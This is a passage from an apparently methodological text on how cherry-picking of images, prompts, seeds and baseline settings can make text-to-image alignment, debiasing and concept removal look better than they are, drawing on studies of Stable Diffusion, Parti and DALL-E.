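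The researchers varied the number of images from 1 to 16 on 120 tasks, and the top scores hardly changed. This is surprising because the best of 16 images should score 1.8 standard deviations above a single image. The most likely explanation is that the judge gave nearly the same score to every image for a prompt, which made the standard deviation tiny. The researchers used one language model as the writer and one image model, OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, so the result provides little evidence about SDXL, an older and weaker model in the same benchmark whose images may vary more.

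### How many base images match one aligned image

Bhatnagar's November 2026 study is the most thorough comparison of selection with alignment in image models. It measures how many images the base model needs for its best one to be as accurate as a single image from the aligned model, a number Bhatnagar calls the exchange rate.

The aligned model is the public Flow-GRPO version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, trained with a reward from GenEval, a test that uses an object detector to check objects, counts, colours and positions. The 398 test prompts are new but follow GenEval's wording. In 258 of them, objects that the detector can recognise are combined in harder ways than in training. The other 140 use everyday objects that it can't recognise. Each model generated at least 32 images per prompt, and 128 for the 156 prompts that were hard for either model.

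An image counted as correct only if it passed two different checks. A vision-language model answered separate questions about each object, count, colour and position, and a detector applied GenEval's rules. The practical picker was a different vision-language model, which answered a single yes-or-no question about whether the image matched the prompt. Before generating any test images, Bhatnagar wrote a dated plan that fixed the picker, the budget of 16 images, the base model's guidance and one main test.

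With a perfect picker, which always finds an image the judges would pass if there is one, the base model needed about 7.5 images per prompt (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0) to match the aligned model's 68.0% success rate with one image. The base model succeeded 41.2% of the time with one image, so about two images would have been enough if all prompts were equally hard. It needed more because its successes were unevenly spread across prompts.

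Practical pickers did much worse. A set of 16 base images contained a correct one for 75.6% of the prompts, but the vision-language picker chose a correct one for only 58.8%. This was 9.3 points below the rate for a single aligned image (95% interval 5.7 to 12.8). Doubling the set to 32 images raised the picker's rate only to 60.3%. Two older pickers, PickScore and CLIPScore, reached about 47% with 16 images, not much above the 41.2% for a random image.

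This result depended on which judge was used. The base model was 9.6 points behind when scored by the detector alone, and 2.0 points ahead when scored by the vision-language judge alone. Bhatnagar therefore had people judge one picked base image and one random aligned image for every prompt, in random order and without knowing which model had made which. They judged 70.4% of the picked base images correct and 75.9% of the aligned ones, a gap of 5.5 points (0.8 to 10.3).

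Bhatnagar decided on this check after seeing the main result, so it is weaker evidence than a planned test. A second check, planned before its images were made, found a gap of 6.5 points (2.0 to 11.1). The two aren't fully independent because they draw on the same stored images, but in both, picking from 16 images fell somewhat short of the training.

Picking the best images closed 17.5 of the 26.8 points between the two models on the automatic judges' scores, about two thirds of the alignment gain, without any change to the base model. An author could present those images as the output of a new alignment method, and readers couldn't tell from a gallery.

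### Why judges fail on selected images

People and programs judged the same 796 images in the first check, so their verdicts can be compared directly.

| Judged by | Best of 16, base model | One aligned image | Difference | Correct images passed (base / aligned) | Wrong images passed (base / aligned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.4% | 75.9% | −5.5 | – | – |
| Detector | 59.5% | 70.4% | −10.8 | 78.9% / 89.7% | 13.6% / 9.4% |
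| Vision-language judge | 77.1% | 76.6% | +0.5 | 95.0% / 95.0% | 34.7% / 18.8% |

The vision-language judge passed wrong images from the base model nearly twice as often as wrong images from the aligned model because of how the images were picked. If two of 16 images are correct, and two of the 14 wrong ones contain a mistake that the picker overlooks, four images will look correct to the picker, who will choose a wrong one half the time. A judge that overlooks the same mistakes would pass only one in seven of the wrong images in a random sample, but it would pass every wrong image the picker chose, and so report that 100% of the picked images are correct when only 50% are.

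In practice, a judge shares only some of the picker's mistakes, but using a different or larger model as the judge didn't eliminate the shared ones. Bhatnagar tested a judge from another model family and one four times the size, and each approved about a third of the wrong picks.

*Calibrate What You SHIP* (Yin, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a related problem in systems that release an image only if its score passes a threshold. A threshold that works for single images can fail when the system picks from many, partly because a hard prompt gets more chances to produce a wrong image that passes. If a wrong image passes 5% of the time, a prompt that the model can't draw yields a released image 5% of the time with one try and 56% of the time with 16. In one test with 16 images per prompt, a threshold set on individual images gave an average error score of 0.310, on a scale from 0 to 1.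 Setting the threshold on the images that the whole system released lowered the score to 0.162.

The detector had the opposite bias and rejected more of the base model's correct images. Most of the difference came from its colour check, which uses the same colour classifier as the training reward. Replacing that classifier left much of the bias in place, so the shared classifier does not fully explain it.

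A small human check can mislead too. The original plan was to collect human labels on only 80 prompts, enough to confirm the direction of a gap of 15 points or more. In that check, the base model was 1.3 points behind, with an interval from 8.8 points behind to 6.3 ahead. A check this imprecise would find a true gap of 5.5 points statistically significant less than a third of the time. A reader who saw only this result might have concluded that picking the best images could replace the training.

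### Where picking runs out

The averages combine very different results for two kinds of prompt. Of the 398 prompts, 79 specify a position, such as one object to the left of another. In a third human check, people looked through up to eight base images per prompt for a correct one. They found one for 52% of the position prompts, while a single aligned image was correct for 92%. On the other 319 prompts, three base images included a correct one 76.2% of the time, about the same as the 75.9% for a single aligned image.

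This part of the check may overstate the base model's performance. One person judged its images one after another and stopped at the first that passed, so the base model had up to eight chances to benefit from a judging mistake, while the aligned model had one. The result for position prompts is more convincing because the base model lost badly despite this advantage.

A better picker couldn't have closed that gap, because none of the eight base images was correct for 38 of the 79 position prompts. Across all 79, people judged 26.6% of the first images correct. If every prompt had that success rate, eight tries would have produced a correct image for about 92% of them. But the base model gets some layouts right fairly often and others almost never.

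Training raised the odds of a correct image about sixfold on average, which is about as good as six tries with the base model when success is rare. The increase was larger on prompts where the base model was weak, so training did more than multiply existing chances. On 33 prompts with a large gain, Bhatnagar also had one model start each image and the other finish it. When the aligned model did the first 8 of 40 steps, 89% of the gain remained, compared with 30% when the order was reversed. The early steps settle the layout, which is consistent with the aligned model's advantage on positions.

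Selecting the best of many base-model images can therefore match much of an alignment gain, but some gains can't be matched by any practical amount of selection. To tell which kind a method has produced, researchers can generate several images with the base model, select the best, and have people check them. The answer will still depend on the prompts. Without the 79 position prompts, people put the best of 16 base images 2.2 points ahead of one aligned image, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

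## Choosing the prompts

A gallery can show the first image drawn for every prompt and still be cherry-picked, because the author may have chosen the prompts after seeing the results. Suppose a model gets 30% of its first images right. An author who writes 40 prompts and draws one image for each can expect about 12 successes, and could publish only those, each truthfully labelled "best of 1". Comparisons between models can be cherry-picked in the same way. If an aligned model succeeds on 40% of prompts and the base model on 30%, independently of each other, 100 prompts will produce about 28 on which only the aligned model succeeds and 18 on which only the base model does. An author could show only the 28 or only the 18, making either model appear to win every time.

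Rerunning the printed prompts with fresh seeds exposes only some cherry-picking. Suppose an author tries 40 prompts and prints the 12 that succeed. If every prompt has the same 30% chance of success, most of the 12 will fail when somebody runs them again. But if the model always succeeds on those 12 and never on the other 28, all 12 will succeed again. Readers who check them will trust the model more than they should, unless they also try prompts that the author didn't print.

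### Prompts refined until they work

Yu and colleagues called one way of choosing prompts "growing the cherry tree". They disclosed that many of the "selected" pictures in the Parti paper came from prompts developed by testing them on the model. A person tried a prompt, looked at the outputs, changed the prompt and tried again, either because the outputs were so good that the person wanted something harder or because none of them was good enough.

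Their worked example starts with a sloth and a van and adds details to each. By the third round, the sloth had two left arms in one picture, and the van was missing from another. Joining the two full descriptions produced, at best, a technically correct picture with the van out of view. When the researchers specified where the sloth stood relative to the van, the outputs turned cartoonish, and a cityscape meant for the side of the van appeared in the background. They then asked for flowers on the van instead of the cityscape and got a strong photorealistic image.

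So the prompt moved towards what the model could draw. The final picture matches its prompt well, but it isn't what the researchers first wanted. A reader who sees only the last prompt and its picture would overestimate how well Parti follows instructions. Much the same happened when they wanted a horse on top of an astronaut. Parti kept drawing the astronaut on the horse until they dropped the word "riding" and asked for a horse sitting on the astronaut's shoulders. Even then, most outputs contained errors.

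For each prompt in the sloth example, Yu and colleagues printed the best and the worst of the eight images that their ranking model placed highest. This is much more informative than a single picture because it shows that the same prompt could produce both a good image and what they call "a confused mess". But it doesn't give a success rate. If the best image is right and the worst is wrong, anywhere from one to seven of the eight could be right. The batch also included images ranked below these eight. If it held 16 images, as in their main experiments, the ranking model had already excluded the lower-ranked half.

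Designers and artists also revise their prompts, so an image made with a refined prompt is fair evidence of what a patient user can get, provided the author says how many rounds of revision it took. It's poor evidence for comparing models, because a prompt refined on one model is tailored to that model. A fair test would either refine prompts separately for each model, with the same number of rounds, or use prompts that somebody wrote before seeing any output.

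Elsewhere in the paper, Yu and colleagues compare four sizes of Parti using top-ranked images that they describe as not cherry-picked. That description applies to the images, but someone still had to choose the handful of prompts from a set of more than 1,600.

### Easy prompts and familiar ones

A small change in a prompt can turn success into failure. When Yu and colleagues asked for five red apples, the six highest-ranked images all had five. When they asked for ten, the top eight images in one batch had 8, 10, 9, 9, 9, 8, 11 and 6. An author could use the first prompt to illustrate that the model can count, or the second to illustrate that it can't, without discarding any of those images.

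The type of prompt can reverse a comparison. Yu and colleagues had people compare Parti's pictures with real ones, using a search system to find the training image closest to each prompt. On captions of everyday photographs, a majority of raters judged Parti's picture more realistic in 45.2% of cases. On PartiPrompts, the researchers' own, more demanding set of prompts, the figure was 63.2%. The search system had no suitable picture for many of the unusual requests, which may have affected how raters judged realism. Both figures are honest results, but reporting only one would mislead readers about how Parti compares with real photographs.

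Prompts that ask for what the training reward checks are one kind of easy prompt. The aligned model in Bhatnagar's study, for example, had its clearest advantage on positions, which its reward checked. A gallery of position prompts would show real progress, but only on what the model had practised. Readers couldn't tell from it whether training had helped with lettering or made the model worse at drawing hands. To find out, they need prompts whose results the reward can't score. New prompts don't solve the problem if they keep the old wording and ask for the same kinds of thing.

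### Leaving people out

Some prompts can't reveal a harm because they leave out its subject. Yu and colleagues explained that they used animals as stand-ins for human characters because of concerns about bias and safety, and that Parti was not intended for making pictures of people. The paper's pictures of sloths, wombats and raccoons are therefore no evidence of how Parti depicts people. Its evidence on that is little more than informal remarks, such as that prompts about wedding clothes seemed to produce stereotypically female and Western dress.

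The early publicity for DALL-E 2 had the same gap. OpenAI began showing the model to a limited group in April 2022. Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022) describes the pictures that spread online: a Shiba Inu in a beret and black turtleneck, a sea otter painted in the style of Vermeer, and a bowl of soup that looked like a knitted monster. About 400 people had access then, and until late June they were not supposed to share realistic faces. The Decoder's *OpenAI's DALL-E 2 may now generate faces* quotes a tester who announced on 21 June that OpenAI had decided that day that sharing them was safe, and that his feed would now consist largely of generated people.

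A ban on sharing faces restricts subject matter regardless of how an image turned out, so it isn't cherry-picking in the strict sense. Its effect on the public was similar, though, because stereotypes about people can hardly show in pictures of otters. OpenAI did publish stereotyped pictures of lawyers and flight attendants in its document on the model's risks and limitations, and Vox reprinted them. But people who saw only the shared pictures would probably have missed the problem.

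### "12x more likely"

In July 2022, OpenAI announced a technique to make DALL-E's pictures of people "more accurately reflect the diversity of the world's population". It works at the system level when a prompt such as "firefighter" describes a person without specifying race or gender. Before-and-after pictures illustrated the change. According to Weights & Biases' *New Improvements To DALL·E 2 Greatly Reduce Bias*, "A photo of a CEO" and "A portrait of a teacher" were among the prompts that had often produced stereotyped results. OpenAI reported that in an internal evaluation after the change, users were 12 times as likely to say that DALL-E's images included people of diverse backgrounds.

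The announcement doesn't give the base rate. If "12 times as likely" compares two percentages, the first can't have been above 8.3%, since 12 times any higher figure would exceed 100%. A rise from 1% to 12% would fit, and so would a rise from 8% to 96%. In the first case, 88% of answers would still be that the images lacked diversity. If OpenAI compared odds instead, a rise from 50% to 92% would also fit.

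The ratio also depends on how many images each user saw, which the announcement doesn't state either. Suppose users say yes whenever a set of images includes at least one woman, and the technique raises the share of images showing women from 2% to 50%.

| Images shown together | Users who say yes before | Users who say yes after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| 4 | 7.8% | 93.8% | 12 |
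| 10 | 18.3% | 99.9% | 5.5 |

The same change to the system could thus be reported as a 25-fold, 12-fold or 5.5-fold improvement.

The choice of prompts matters at least as much. If the evaluation used only prompts to which the technique applies, the figure describes the results for those prompts, not DALL-E's pictures of people in general. A user who asks for "a happy couple" or "an African man standing next to a house" may see no benefit. When Gizmodo later asked about bias in DALL-E 2, a spokesperson still pointed to the July announcement.

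### What independent audits of DALL-E 2 found

Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale*, tested DALL-E with OpenAI's measures against bias in place. For occupations, they found a range of skin tones and of stereotypically masculine and feminine features, so the mitigation seemed to work on the kind of prompt OpenAI had advertised. Other prompts still produced stereotypes. An African man's house looked simpler and more worn than an American man's. For "a disabled woman leading a meeting", the visibly disabled person seemed to be listening to someone else lead, a problem that disappeared when "blonde" replaced "disabled". Happy couples and families were heterosexual. The researchers suggest that OpenAI had addressed occupations because computer scientists had studied bias there the most.

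Bianchi and colleagues chose these prompts too, openly setting out to present striking examples, partly to counterbalance the flattering pictures that people had cherry-picked and posted online. Every DALL-E example came from the first page of results, so the images can't have been very rare for those prompts. The examples support the claim that the mitigation left serious gaps, but they don't establish how many ordinary prompts would produce something similar.

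Audits that count images over a fixed list of prompts can estimate rates, at least for that list. Naik and Nushi (2023), in *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens*, used 43 occupations and found that DALL-E 2's share of women was within five percentage points of US labour statistics for only eight of them. In 72% of the occupations, its images showed no Black workers. For the prompt "person", 70% of its images showed men. Stable Diffusion, the other model in the study, produced women in 66% of its images for "person", so an audit of that prompt alone would have missed that it under-represented women as bartenders, telemarketers and technical writers.

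The lack of Black workers is hard to reconcile with the varied skin tones that Bianchi and colleagues saw. The two teams may have used different versions of the product, or one team may have accessed the model in a way that bypassed the system-level technique. *Bias in Generative AI* (2024) found bias in the same direction as Naik and Nushi did. Women and Black people both appeared significantly less often in its DALL-E 2 occupational portraits than in the US workforce, where their shares were 46.8% and 12.6%.

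Studies of a single profession give a milder picture. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, 64.2% of DALL-E 2's anaesthesiologists appeared White, close to the share in the American professional society that the study used for comparison. However, the evaluators' agreement on race and ethnicity ranged from a kappa of 0.13 for one role drawn by DALL-E 2 to 0.87 for another drawn by Midjourney, a rival product, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Assessment of the bias of artificial intelligence generated images* (Cevik, 2023), nine of 32 surgeons drawn by DALL-E 2 were women, or 28%. With so few images, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 45%. None of these audits compares DALL-E 2 before and after the mitigation on the same prompts, which would be necessary to check the factor of 12.

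### Measuring stereotyped defaults in 2026

Counting the people drawn for a list of occupations is still a common method, and the choice of occupations affects the result. *The Digital Mirror* (2025) sorted occupations by the share of their workers in Finland who are women, and counted the women in images from two products.

| Occupations, by share of women in Finland | Women in Ideogram's images | Women in DALL-E 3's images |
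|---|---|---|
| Over 90% women | 98.3% | 46.8% |
| Mostly women | 64.8% | 8.9% |
| Balanced | 48.4% | 3.2% |
| Mostly men | 34.8% | 0% |
| Under 10% women | 7.6% | 1.8% |

An author who used only the first group could report that DALL-E 3 draws almost as many women as men. With balanced occupations, the same model draws about one woman in 31 images. *Evaluating and comparing gender bias across four text-to-image models* (2025) found that OpenAI's DALL-E nearly always drew significantly more women than men. Differences in the prompts, the version or the software around the model could all explain the disagreement, so neither result should be repeated as a general fact about "DALL-E".

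Averages over many prompts can also hide the prompts that matter most. *Visual representation bias in artificial intelligence–generated depictions* examined 4,400 images of ten medical roles generated by four models. On average, 68.5% of the people shown were male, but the share was up to 90% in leadership positions.

A model could draw equal numbers of men and women and still depict them differently, so measuring the share of women isn't enough. *Strike a POSE* (2026) therefore states the gender in the prompt, as in "a realistic photograph of a woman working as" a given occupation, and compares how men and women appear across 20 occupations. It tests its remedy on 1,000 pairs of images from seeds not used to develop it. But the researchers used the same occupations to find the stereotypes, so the result shows that the remedy works on new images and leaves open whether it works for other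 occupations.

*IMPLICIT-Bench* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) goes beyond occupations. It takes stereotypes that earlier researchers had collected in writing and turns each into three prompts for the same scene. One prompt leaves the relevant attribute open, one specifies the stereotype and one specifies its opposite. With the attribute left open, Qwen-Image, a public model, drew the stereotype in 52.5% of images and the opposite in 5.4%, according to one automatic judge. A second judge put the figures at 37.0% and 3.5%, and labelled most of the images "neither". By both judges' figures, the stereotype appeared about ten times as often as its opposite.

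The 52.5% is not an estimate for ordinary prompts, because Dai and colleagues kept 1,831 of 4,705 candidate scenes on the basis that Qwen-Image's images for them leaned towards the stereotype. In a check on new images, the images leaned that way again for 61.2% of the kept scenes, compared with 8.7% of the rejected ones. Weighted by the number of scenes in each group, the rate for all the candidates is about 29%. The researchers say they wanted a set of difficult cases. A developer who tested only on the rejected scenes could make Qwen-Image look nearly free of stereotypes.

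Newer commercial models did no better on the same prompts. On a scale from 0 to 5 (most stereotyped), OpenAI's GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49 and Qwen-Image 3.39, even though Qwen-Image's own stereotypes had determined which scenes were kept. GPT Image 2 also matched the prompt in 99.6% of its images, so a model can follow prompts almost perfectly and still fill in unspecified details with stereotypes. Google's Nano Banana 2 had the lowest average, 3.16, but it returned no image for 21.2% of requests, mostly about race, religion and professions. Its average could be between about 2.5 and 3.6 depending on what the missing images would have looked like, so its place in the ranking is uncertain.

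The three-prompt design also shows how stereotypes distort a test of prompt-following. In scenes where all three of Qwen-Image's open-ended images showed the stereotype, the model followed 97% of requests for the stereotype but only 54% of requests for the opposite. When asked for "a woman mover helping with relocation", it drew a man in every image sampled. An author who happens to choose stereotypical prompts, such as male movers and female nurses, will therefore overestimate how well the model follows instructions.

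A debiasing method can also look better than it is when developers demonstrate it on prompts whose stereotype they already know. Dai and colleagues tried rewriting the prompts and steering the model's internal representation of them. A combined score for bias and prompt-following rose by up to 9.5 points when they gave the method the stereotype each prompt evoked, but by at most 2.9 points when the method had to look up the stereotype itself. Users would get something closer to the smaller gain, because the method would have to look up the stereotypes for their prompts.

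A study of "bias" may not use prompts about people. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) found that general-purpose models were becoming less biased over time. They tested 103 models on prompts for 100 random objects, with three images each, and counted such things as an unrequested tree in a picture of an apple. They argue that social bias is one form of a broader tendency, which may be right. But a model could stop adding trees to pictures of apples and still draw every CEO as a man, so the trend they found isn't evidence that stereotypes about people have declined.

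### Testing whether a concept is gone

Concept removal is easy to demonstrate with a few target prompts. If developers remove a painter's style, they can enter the painter's name before and after the removal and show that the style has disappeared. This tests only whether the name still produces the style, but ordinary users also refer to things indirectly. Yu and colleagues' opening gallery includes pictures that Parti made from a 67-word description of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* that mentions neither the painter nor the title.

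More seeds for the same prompt don't help here, because the developers need to sample different wordings. Suppose a removed concept still appears under one in ten of the ordinary ways people refer to it. Four randomly chosen wordings would have a 66% chance of including none that fail, however many images the developers drew for each. The developers would need 29 wordings to have a 95% chance of including at least one that fails.

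Removing a concept can also remove more than intended, and target prompts can't reveal this. According to Vox, OpenAI's researchers tried to filter sexual content out of DALL-E 2's training data, partly because such content could do disproportionate harm to women, and found that the model then generated fewer images of women in general. Detecting this required counting the women in images that had nothing to do with sex.

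General quality needs a separate, fairly large test. If a model gets 80% of ordinary prompts right and removal lowers this to 70%, developers need about 290 independent images from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. For a drop to 75%, they need about 1,100 from each. A page of before-and-after pictures could easily show no difference in either case.

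## Side-by-side comparison with a baseline

Before-and-after comparisons usually show the base model's image beside the aligned model's for each prompt, often with both generated from the same seed. *A Minimalist Method for Fine-tuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) gives the usual reason in a figure caption, that a shared seed makes the comparison fair. It is fair in that neither model gets luckier starting noise, but researchers still choose which pairs to print, which settings to give the base model, and how many seeds to show for each prompt.

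### What a shared seed adds

Related models tend to turn the same noise into similar pictures. *The Journey, Not the Destination* (2023) compared several versions of Stable Diffusion and found that their images looked much more alike when the models shared a seed than when each had its own. If both models draw a dog on a beach from the same angle, readers can more easily see what the training changed.

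A shared seed can also make a measurement more precise. Let $X$ be the quality of the aligned model's image and $Y$ the quality of the base model's image for the same prompt. The variance of the difference is

$$\operatorname{Var}(X-Y)=\operatorname{Var}X+\operatorname{Var}Y-2\operatorname{Cov}(X,Y)$$

For a given prompt, the covariance between the two models' scores is zero with separate seeds, but positive with a shared seed if noise that leads to a high score for one model tends to do so for the other. If both models' scores have variance $\sigma^2$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the difference is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, and averaging over $M$ independent pairs divides it by $M$. *FlowCred* (2026), a study of training for video generators, derives the same result without assuming equal variances. Matching the precision of 100 pairs with separate seeds takes 50 pairs with shared seeds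 if the correlation is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9.

Without any correlation, the gain disappears. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows this in an economic simulation, where sharing a seed helped only to the extent that it made the outcomes under two policies correlated. In image models, the correlation depends on what the training changed. Training that alters only texture or colour should leave the layout from each seed mostly intact, but training that changes the early denoising steps, which settle the layout, can produce an entirely different picture from the same noise.

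The aligned model in Bhatnagar's study seems to have changed in this second way, since most of its gain came from the first 8 of 40 steps. Bhatnagar also found no sign that it succeeded mainly on seeds where the base model had come close. Among the base model's failures on a given prompt, one judge's score for the failed image predicted no better than chance whether the other judge would pass the aligned model's image from the same seed. It is more accurate to say that the aligned model drew a new picture than that training repaired the first one, though readers who see such a pair will probably assume a repair.

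Using the same seed doesn't guarantee the same noise. Models that work at different image sizes or with different compressed codes need noise of different shapes, so a shared seed means little in a comparison between rival companies' products. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found that even for one model, the batch size, numerical precision or type of graphics card can change the image from a given seed.

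### Choosing among the pairs

Suppose an aligned model and its base model are equally good, and an author generates 200 pairs of images with shared seeds and prints the six that most favour the aligned model. If the differences within pairs are normally distributed, those six pairs favour the aligned model by an average of about 2.2 standard deviations of those differences. The six pairs at the other end favour the base model by just as much.

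A method that raised quality by half a standard deviation of the pair difference would win 69% of pairs, and a random page of its pairs would show an average gap of 0.5. The chosen page from the useless method therefore shows a gap more than four times as large as the gap on a random page from a useful one.

About half of the 2.2 comes from aligned images that are better than usual for their model, and the other half from base images that are worse than usual. Readers who expect authors to show their best work may allow for the better aligned images but overlook that the base images are worse than usual.

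A shared seed reduces the effect of cherry-picking somewhat, because it makes the differences within pairs smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the six chosen pairs differ by 2.2 standard deviations of single-image quality, compared with 3.1 if there is no correlation. But a shared seed also makes the chosen pairs more convincing, because two pictures of the same dog on the same beach look like a controlled experiment. Readers can't tell from the pictures that the author left out 194 other pairs.

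Scoring every pair keeps cherry-picking from affecting the scores. *Images Talk Back* (2026) tests a new way of guiding image models. The researchers gave each method the same 553 prompts and the same starting noise for six seeds per prompt. They scored all 3,318 images from each method and didn't adjust a method's settings to suit a particular benchmark. Any pictures printed beside the scores still need a selection rule.

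### Repaired and broken images

Bhatnagar's study ran both models on 398 prompts with 32 seeds each, producing 12,736 pairs from which an author might choose examples. Using the same seeds, the aligned model produced a correct image in 51.7% of the cases where the base model had failed, and failed in 7.7% of the cases where the base model had succeeded.

To convert these percentages into numbers of pairs, we need the base model's success rate. The 41.2% from Bhatnagar's main comparison doesn't apply, because the base model ran at a guidance scale of 7 there and at 4.5 here. Bhatnagar doesn't report the rate at 4.5 on these prompts, but it follows from the aligned model's overall success rate of 68.0%. If the base model's rate is $b$, then

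$$0.680 = 0.517\,(1-b) + 0.923\,b$$

which gives $b \approx 40.1\%$. The pairs then divide as follows.

| Base model's image | Aligned model's image | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | about 3,940 | 31% |
| Correct | Wrong | about 390 | 3% |
| Correct | Correct | about 4,720 | 37% |
| Wrong | Wrong | about 3,680 | 29% |

At twelve pairs to a page, an author could fill more than 300 pages with pairs in which only the aligned model succeeds, and a critic could fill more than 30 with pairs in which only the base model does. All of these pairs would be genuine, and the two images in each would share a seed.

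This alignment method works, with ten wins for every loss, but twelve independent random pairs would all be wins only about once in 1.3 million draws, so a page with twelve wins was almost certainly selected. The page also can't show how large the improvement is. The aligned model's lead of 28 percentage points is the share of pairs it repaired minus the share it broke. A method that repaired 50% of all pairs and broke 22% would have the same lead, and its author could also print a page of twelve wins.

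The counts also show that pairing made the comparison more precise. Across all the pairs, the two models' results correlate at about 0.43, so 57 pairs are about as precise as 100 comparisons between images with unrelated prompts and seeds. Most of this gain probably comes from sharing the prompt, because some prompts are hard for both models.

These figures depend on the judges. An image counts as "wrong" here if at least one of two automatic judges rejected it, and people were more lenient, especially towards the base model. In one of Bhatnagar's human checks, with the base model at a guidance scale of 7, people accepted 58.0% of single base images and 79.1% of single aligned ones, a lead of 21 points. So some of the 3,940 apparent repairs must have started from an image that a person would have accepted.

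### A baseline at poor settings

An author can also make alignment look more effective by running the base model with poor settings. Before the main tests, Bhatnagar tried four guidance scales on 87 prompts set aside for tuning. A single image from the base model was correct 22.1% of the time without guidance, 39.6% at a scale of 2.5, 43.6% at 4.5 and 45.3% at 7. Leaving guidance off would roughly halve the baseline's accuracy, and readers couldn't tell from the pictures that it was off.

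The choice can change a study's conclusion. Bhatnagar also tested DiffusionNFT, another trained version of the same base model, which needs no guidance. With a perfect picker, the base model at its tuned guidance scale needed about 5.2 images per prompt to match one image from DiffusionNFT. Without guidance, it needed more than 32. The second comparison is reasonable because guidance nearly doubles the compute per image, and without it both models use the same amount. But readers who saw only that comparison would credit the training with much of the improvement that guidance can provide on its own.

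The study used images of 512 by 512 pixels, which might also have handicapped the base model. To check, Bhatnagar ran the base model at 1,024 by 1,024 on 86 of the test prompts. Its success rate changed by 1.5 points, with an interval from −2.6 to +5.5, so the smaller size was no clear disadvantage.

Programs that predict human preference can give higher scores to strongly guided images even when the guidance makes them worse. In *Guidance Matters* (2026), researchers generated "An astronaut riding a horse" with Stable Diffusion XL and raised the guidance scale from 5.5 to 20. The image began to deteriorate, but its score from HPS v2, one such program, rose from 31.45 to 32.60.

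The researchers then tested eight methods meant to improve on ordinary guidance, and asked how much of each method's benefit was just stronger guidance. They split each method's push on the model's prediction into a part in the direction of ordinary guidance and a part at right angles to it:

$$\tilde\epsilon^{*} = \epsilon_{\text{uncond}} + \omega^{e}\,\Delta\epsilon + \epsilon^{\perp}$$

Here $\tilde\epsilon^{*}$ is the method's final prediction, $\epsilon_{\text{uncond}}$ is the prediction without the prompt, $\Delta\epsilon$ is the difference the prompt makes, and $\epsilon^{\perp}$ is the part at right angles to $\Delta\epsilon$. The method's effective guidance scale is $\omega^{e}$. The researchers averaged it over all the steps, used the average as the scale for ordinary guidance, and repeated the comparison.

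Against this stronger baseline, all eight methods had lower win rates by the automatic scores, and raising the guidance scale was competitive with most of them. The researchers had built one of the eight as a decoy. It blanks out random words in the prompt to create a weaker prediction, then steers away from that prediction. It did well in the conventional test without making better images than ordinary guidance. These methods don't retrain the model, but anyone who uses a preference score to compare an aligned model with a base model at one guidance scale can be misled in the same way. A fairer test would run both models at several scales and compare their best results.

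### Loss of variety

Showing one image per prompt also hides a loss of variety. Suppose one in five of a base model's apples is green, and the aligned model draws only red ones. With one image from each model, readers would most likely see two red apples. Four images from the base model would include a green apple 59% of the time, and eight would include one 83% of the time.

Bhatnagar counts clearly different images with the Vendi score, which was 4.3 for 32 images from the base model and 3.1 for 32 from the aligned one. A program calculates the score from the similarity between each pair of images. The score ranges from 1, if all the images are alike, to the number of images in the set, if they have nothing in common. The base model ran at a guidance scale of 7 in that comparison. At a scale of 4.5 it scored 4.86, so the stronger guidance had already removed some of its variety.

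Losing some variety could be welcome, because wrong images add variety too. Bhatnagar therefore compared only correct images, on the 202 prompts where each model had at least eight. Eight correct images were equivalent to 2.61 different ones for the base model and 2.19 for the aligned model, so training had also reduced the variety of correct images. The loss can be much larger. In *All Seeds Are Not Equal* (2024), retraining all of a model's parameters lowered its recall, a measure of how much of the variety in real images it covers, from 76.7 to 33.1. A narrower form of retraining lowered it only to 71.3.

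Showing more seeds helps only if viewers know what to look for. In *Benchmarking Diversity in Image Generation via Attribute-Conditional Human Evaluation*, Albuquerque, Ktena and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge which of two sets of images was more diverse. The researchers first tried several versions of the question on ten cases with known answers.

| Question put to the raters | Correct with sets of 4 | Correct with sets of 8 |
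|---|---|---|
| Which set is more diverse? | 30.0% | 26.7% |
| Which set is more diverse in a named attribute, such as colour? | 82.5% | 53.3% |
| The same, after counting the variants in each set | – | 77.9% |

When the researchers didn't name an attribute, the raters did no better than chance. They may have counted a change of object as diversity when the researchers meant a change of material. Larger sets also made the task harder until the researchers asked the raters for a count.

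The main study used the version with counting and 86 pairs of a concept and an attribute, such as apples and their colour. Each of five models generated 20 images per concept, which the researchers combined at random into ten sets of eight. Five raters judged each comparison between sets. Across the pilot and the main study, 20 raters gave 24,591 answers. Agreement was high, with Krippendorff's alpha above 0.8 for every pair of models.

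No model was significantly more diverse than Google's Imagen 3 or Black Forest Labs' Flux 1.1, while two older Google models, Imagen 2.5 and Muse 2.2, beat none of the others. The study compares finished models, so it doesn't measure what any alignment method did to them. The same method could measure this by comparing a base model with its aligned version.

Automatic measures are less dependable. Albuquerque and colleagues found that the Vendi score agreed with the raters about which set was more diverse in roughly 65% of cases, and in about 80% when the raters' counts differed by more than four. The score for a single prompt is therefore not very reliable, but Bhatnagar's figures are averages over hundreds of prompts, so they can still reveal a general loss.

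### A style learned from the reward

A model trained to raise a score may learn a look that scores well and apply it to everything. Hong and colleagues studied this by training Janus-Pro, a small autoregressive image model, with different rewards for about 3,000 steps. The rewards were HPS, which predicts human preference, an object detector, a vision-language model that checks whether the image matches the prompt, and a combination of HPS and the detector. During training, they tracked each model on eight scores, including those it wasn't trained on.

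Training on HPS raised preference and aesthetic scores but lowered prompt-matching scores. Training on the detector or the vision-language model had roughly the opposite effect. The HPS model produced vivid, over-saturated colours, while the models trained to match the prompt produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects. Combining HPS with the detector made the gains more even, but the colours were still unrealistic. Defects such as extra limbs appeared under every reward.

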